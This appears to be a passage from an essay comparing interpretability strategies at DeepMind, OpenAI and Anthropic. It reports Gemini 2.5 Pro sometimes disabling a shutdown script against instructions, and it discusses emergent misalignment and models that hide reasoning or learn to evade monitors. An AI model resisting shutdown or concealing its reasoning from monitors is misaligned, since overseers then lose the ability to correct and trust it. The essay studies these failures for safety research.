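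DeepMind now measures its progress with proxy tasks. A proxy task stands in for a goal that researchers cannot test yet, but it can be attempted on today's models and has a clear result. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested, the proxy task might be to suppress a current model's ability to recognise tests. Other examples are finding an aim that researchers planted in a model, or predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

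The team adopted this approach after its experience with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, it judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. The scores improved, but the researchers did not know how small the error had to be or what a smaller error would let anyone do. They learned more by testing whether classifiers built on the features worked better on unfamiliar data, and found that they mostly did not.

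Proxy tasks can mislead too. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that works only when the model explicitly tells itself to lie. It would score well on a benchmark full of such cases but miss a model that deceives strategically. Researchers therefore have to keep checking that success at the task is still evidence of progress toward the goal.

The team also recommends trying simple methods first, even if they use no white-box evidence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved mathematics problems in a computer terminal. The researchers told the model that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all. The model could prevent this by disabling a script, and it sometimes did, even after they explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused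 because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When the researchers added that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

Anthropic's first account of the Mythos 5 incident, which it later withdrew, also relied on a chain of thought that suggested an honest mistake. DeepMind went further by changing the instructions and got a different result, which shows that the conflict between instructions contributed to the behaviour. This does not completely rule out a mild tendency to resist shutdown, because a firmer instruction could override that too.

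Google DeepMind changed its aims by giving up hope of proving that a model is safe. In a companion piece, the team writes that interpretability often produces unexpected insights but is rarely complete or precise. The team would rather establish whether a model that introduced a security hole was scheming or confused than try to show that it never schemes. Evidence about a single case can be good enough to act on, but a claim about everything a model might do has to cover situations that nobody has examined.

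The new strategy has drawn criticism from people who value basic science. DeepMind aims to decide within about two weeks whether an exploratory direction is working, and a commenter on its post objects that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and wants some of the field to continue it. But it thinks researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects instead that comparing every method with simple black-box alternatives favors methods that outperform those alternatives, whether or not they produce understanding. It argues that natural language autoencoders neither outperform the alternatives nor produce understanding. That seems too harsh, since they helped Anthropic trace Claude's unexpected Russian answers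 to faulty training data.

### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who helped train sparse models to make their circuits readable, defends the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), writing for himself rather than for OpenAI. He compares mechanistic understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect any value at any point in a program. Printing a few values as the program runs gives only small and sometimes misleading clues, and programmers who switch to a debugger often discover that they had made several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help most when a model's outward behaviour fits more than one explanation, for example when the model might be scheming.

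He also argues that understanding lasts longer than a fix that merely works, because he expects AGI to look very different from current models. A developer who knows why a safety method works can better predict which changes would break it, while one who found it by trial and error may get no warning.

Gao also thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding without waiting for a practical use. To test an explanation of a feature, they can use it to predict how active the feature should be, replace the real values in the model with those predictions, and see how much worse the model performs. To test a circuit, they can replace the activations that supposedly don't matter with values from other inputs. He says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised, so those tests can't yet show which method is best. Researchers therefore use weaker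 tests and tighten them over time.

Gao says his team can now explain simple behaviours with about half a dozen channels and neurons. In 2022, researchers used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads to explain a behaviour of similar complexity. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit contained over 1,500, and the researchers did not try to explain the feed-forward steps. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models to be readable instead of explaining existing ones. In their report on these sparse models, he and his colleagues call the work "a very ambitious bet". Gao hopes the next steps will lead to a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, which could then teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

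The two sides agree that research needs regular contact with evidence. DeepMind also regards complete reverse engineering as one of several approaches that might succeed. They disagree about what to measure. Gao would count an explanation as progress if it captured more of a small model's computation, even if nobody could use it yet. DeepMind would judge the work by whether it helped with a task on a modern model. It is also wary of starting with very small models, because their quirks may not carry over to large ones.

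DeepMind and Gao also have different expectations about future AI. DeepMind thinks that if dangerous systems arrive soon, they will probably resemble today's language models, and it doubts that anyone can predict which basic findings will still apply to very different systems. On this view, a complete account of GPT-1 could come too late to help. If Gao is right, many of the probes and steering directions that work today will need replacing, and they may stop working without any sign.

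The lender's engineer has a similar choice. She could stop the model's decisions from depending on surnames, and test this by swapping surnames, without learning how the model infers ethnicity. That might be enough for this model, but she would have to start again when the lender buys a new one.

A commenter on Gao's essay questions whether his aim is clear enough to pursue. The commenter argues that if full understanding means one person can answer any question about a model, it is impossible because the model contains too much detail. Unlimited time for each question wouldn't solve this, since she would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates her answer. If full understanding only means that her answers are better supported than those from simpler methods, the commenter sees little reason to distinguish it from pragmatic interpretability. Gao admits that he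 has no watertight definition and that full understanding may be impossible, but he thinks the possible benefit justifies the attempt.

### Anthropic's priorities at the end of 2026

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change similar to DeepMind's. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words, and on finding root causes of unwanted behaviour.

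Lindsey argues for monitoring because written reasoning is becoming less useful. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than its predecessor's. If models do more of their work internally, people who read only the text will miss more problems. The case for finding root causes comes from incidents such as the attacks on real people's systems, which developers have to explain publicly. The explanation often depends on what the model represented when it acted, or on which parts of its context influenced the decision.

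These reasons explain why Anthropic needs white-box methods, but they are not evidence that the methods work well enough. In the Mythos 5 investigation, edited transcripts gave clearer results than activation readings. The argument for monitoring activations currently depends more on the expected decline of chain-of-thought monitoring than on a record of catching misconduct that other methods missed.

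The team still does some basic research on model cognition and on generalisation, which is how a model extends what it learned in training to new situations. Generalisation matters for safety because models trained to write insecure code became malicious on unrelated subjects, a result known as emergent misalignment. Lindsey wants to describe what models do at several levels of abstraction, so the team no longer has to identify every small component before studying larger patterns. Its earlier work on the J-space fits this approach.

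Lindsey's team may also work differently from DeepMind. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but less helpful during the research. His team tends to pick an interesting behaviour and try many tools on it until they understand what is happening. DeepMind considers the team unusually successful at this but doubts that most researchers could do the same.

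In a comment on Gao's essay, one of his supporters points out that training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide what the monitor detects, and that merely using the monitor to choose between finished models creates the same pressure more slowly. The commenter thinks deeper understanding would help because developers could correct the cause of a problem, and because it might be harder for a model to hide from. The second advantage is untested, because nobody has a complete account of a large model to test it with.

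### Doubts about mechanisms and guarantees

Other critics doubt that researchers should look for detailed mechanisms at all. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that a flawed assumption at the root of the field is why years of effort have failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave. In their view, complex systems are hard to reduce to simple mechanisms, so researchers should begin with higher-level patterns. Weather forecasters, for example, predict storms from pressure and temperature, and following individual air molecules would not help them.

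Their verdict on the results is too sweeping. Researchers had already used Anthropic's circuit for addition, published two months earlier, to change the year that a model predicted for a journal citation, in a text with no obvious connection to arithmetic. Their doubts about scale have held up better. The most complete explanations still concern small models or narrow tasks, and both Anthropic and DeepMind have since moved towards higher-level questions.

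Researchers can still study mechanisms after that change, since an explanation in terms of a persona can be causal if changing the persona's direction changes the output. They still have to test such an explanation, because a label like "toxic persona" is easy to understand and so easy to accept without checking.

In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire says it believes engineers can build leading AI systems that people understand, but is unsure whether they will do so before companies widely deploy superintelligent models. The company sells interpretability, so it has an interest in this being possible. Cammarata's claim that most neurons are readable, also from Goodfire, would remove one obstacle if correct, though labelled neurons alone would not show how they work together.

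Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably detect deception by itself. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and that he sees no realistic prospect of the robust guarantees some people want. But he thinks the methods have already been useful for safety and can be one of several layers of protection.

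How much a layer of monitoring adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose a monitor that reads the chain of thought misses 40% of deceptions, and a probe on the activations misses 50%. If their failures are independent, only 20% of deceptions get past both. If the probe misses every case that the first monitor misses, 40% get past both, and the probe adds nothing. DeepMind expects white-box tools to fail in different cases from other methods. The results for Opus 4.6 give this some support, because in several evaluations its natural language autoencoder indicated that the model recognized it was being tested, even though the model never wrote this down.

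The computer scientists Eric Horvitz and Robert West warned in 2026 that understanding of AI is falling behind its capability. Nobody can measure the gap exactly, because understanding and capability have no common unit. But the changes of strategy at DeepMind and Anthropic support the warning, since both teams found that models had developed faster than the methods for explaining them.

One reply is that more capable AI can also do more interpretability research. Google DeepMind wants to develop agents that form and test explanations, and notes that agents will only get better. Such agents would save much labour, but people would also have to check their work. The AuditBench investigator agent often failed to use helpful techniques, and a more capable agent might produce explanations that are more convincing without being more faithful.

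### What would count as success

Gao considers an account successful if it is complete enough to replace the parts of the model it describes. The bracket circuit comes close, and researchers also used it to correctly predict mistakes, but it explains one small task in a small model. DeepMind accepts a much less complete account if it predicts something that could have turned out otherwise or helps with an important task. By that standard, its explanation of Gemini's resistance to shutdown succeeded even though the researchers never examined the model's activations.

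The "MRI" for AI models that Amodei proposes has to find faults that developers don't yet know to look for, then show whether their fixes worked. Anthropic's new priorities divide this work into monitoring, which provides warnings, and root-cause analysis, which guides repairs. A monitor can be useful without explaining anything if it uses little enough compute to run all the time, raises few enough false alarms for people to investigate them, and warns people before harm occurs. A causal explanation that takes a month to produce is too late to stop an attack, but it may prevent the next one.

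Success at one of these jobs can be mistaken for success at the other. Suppose the lender's engineer retrains her model until an ethnicity probe stops giving warnings. If swapping surnames still changes who gets a loan, she hasn't fixed the problem and can no longer use the probe to detect it.
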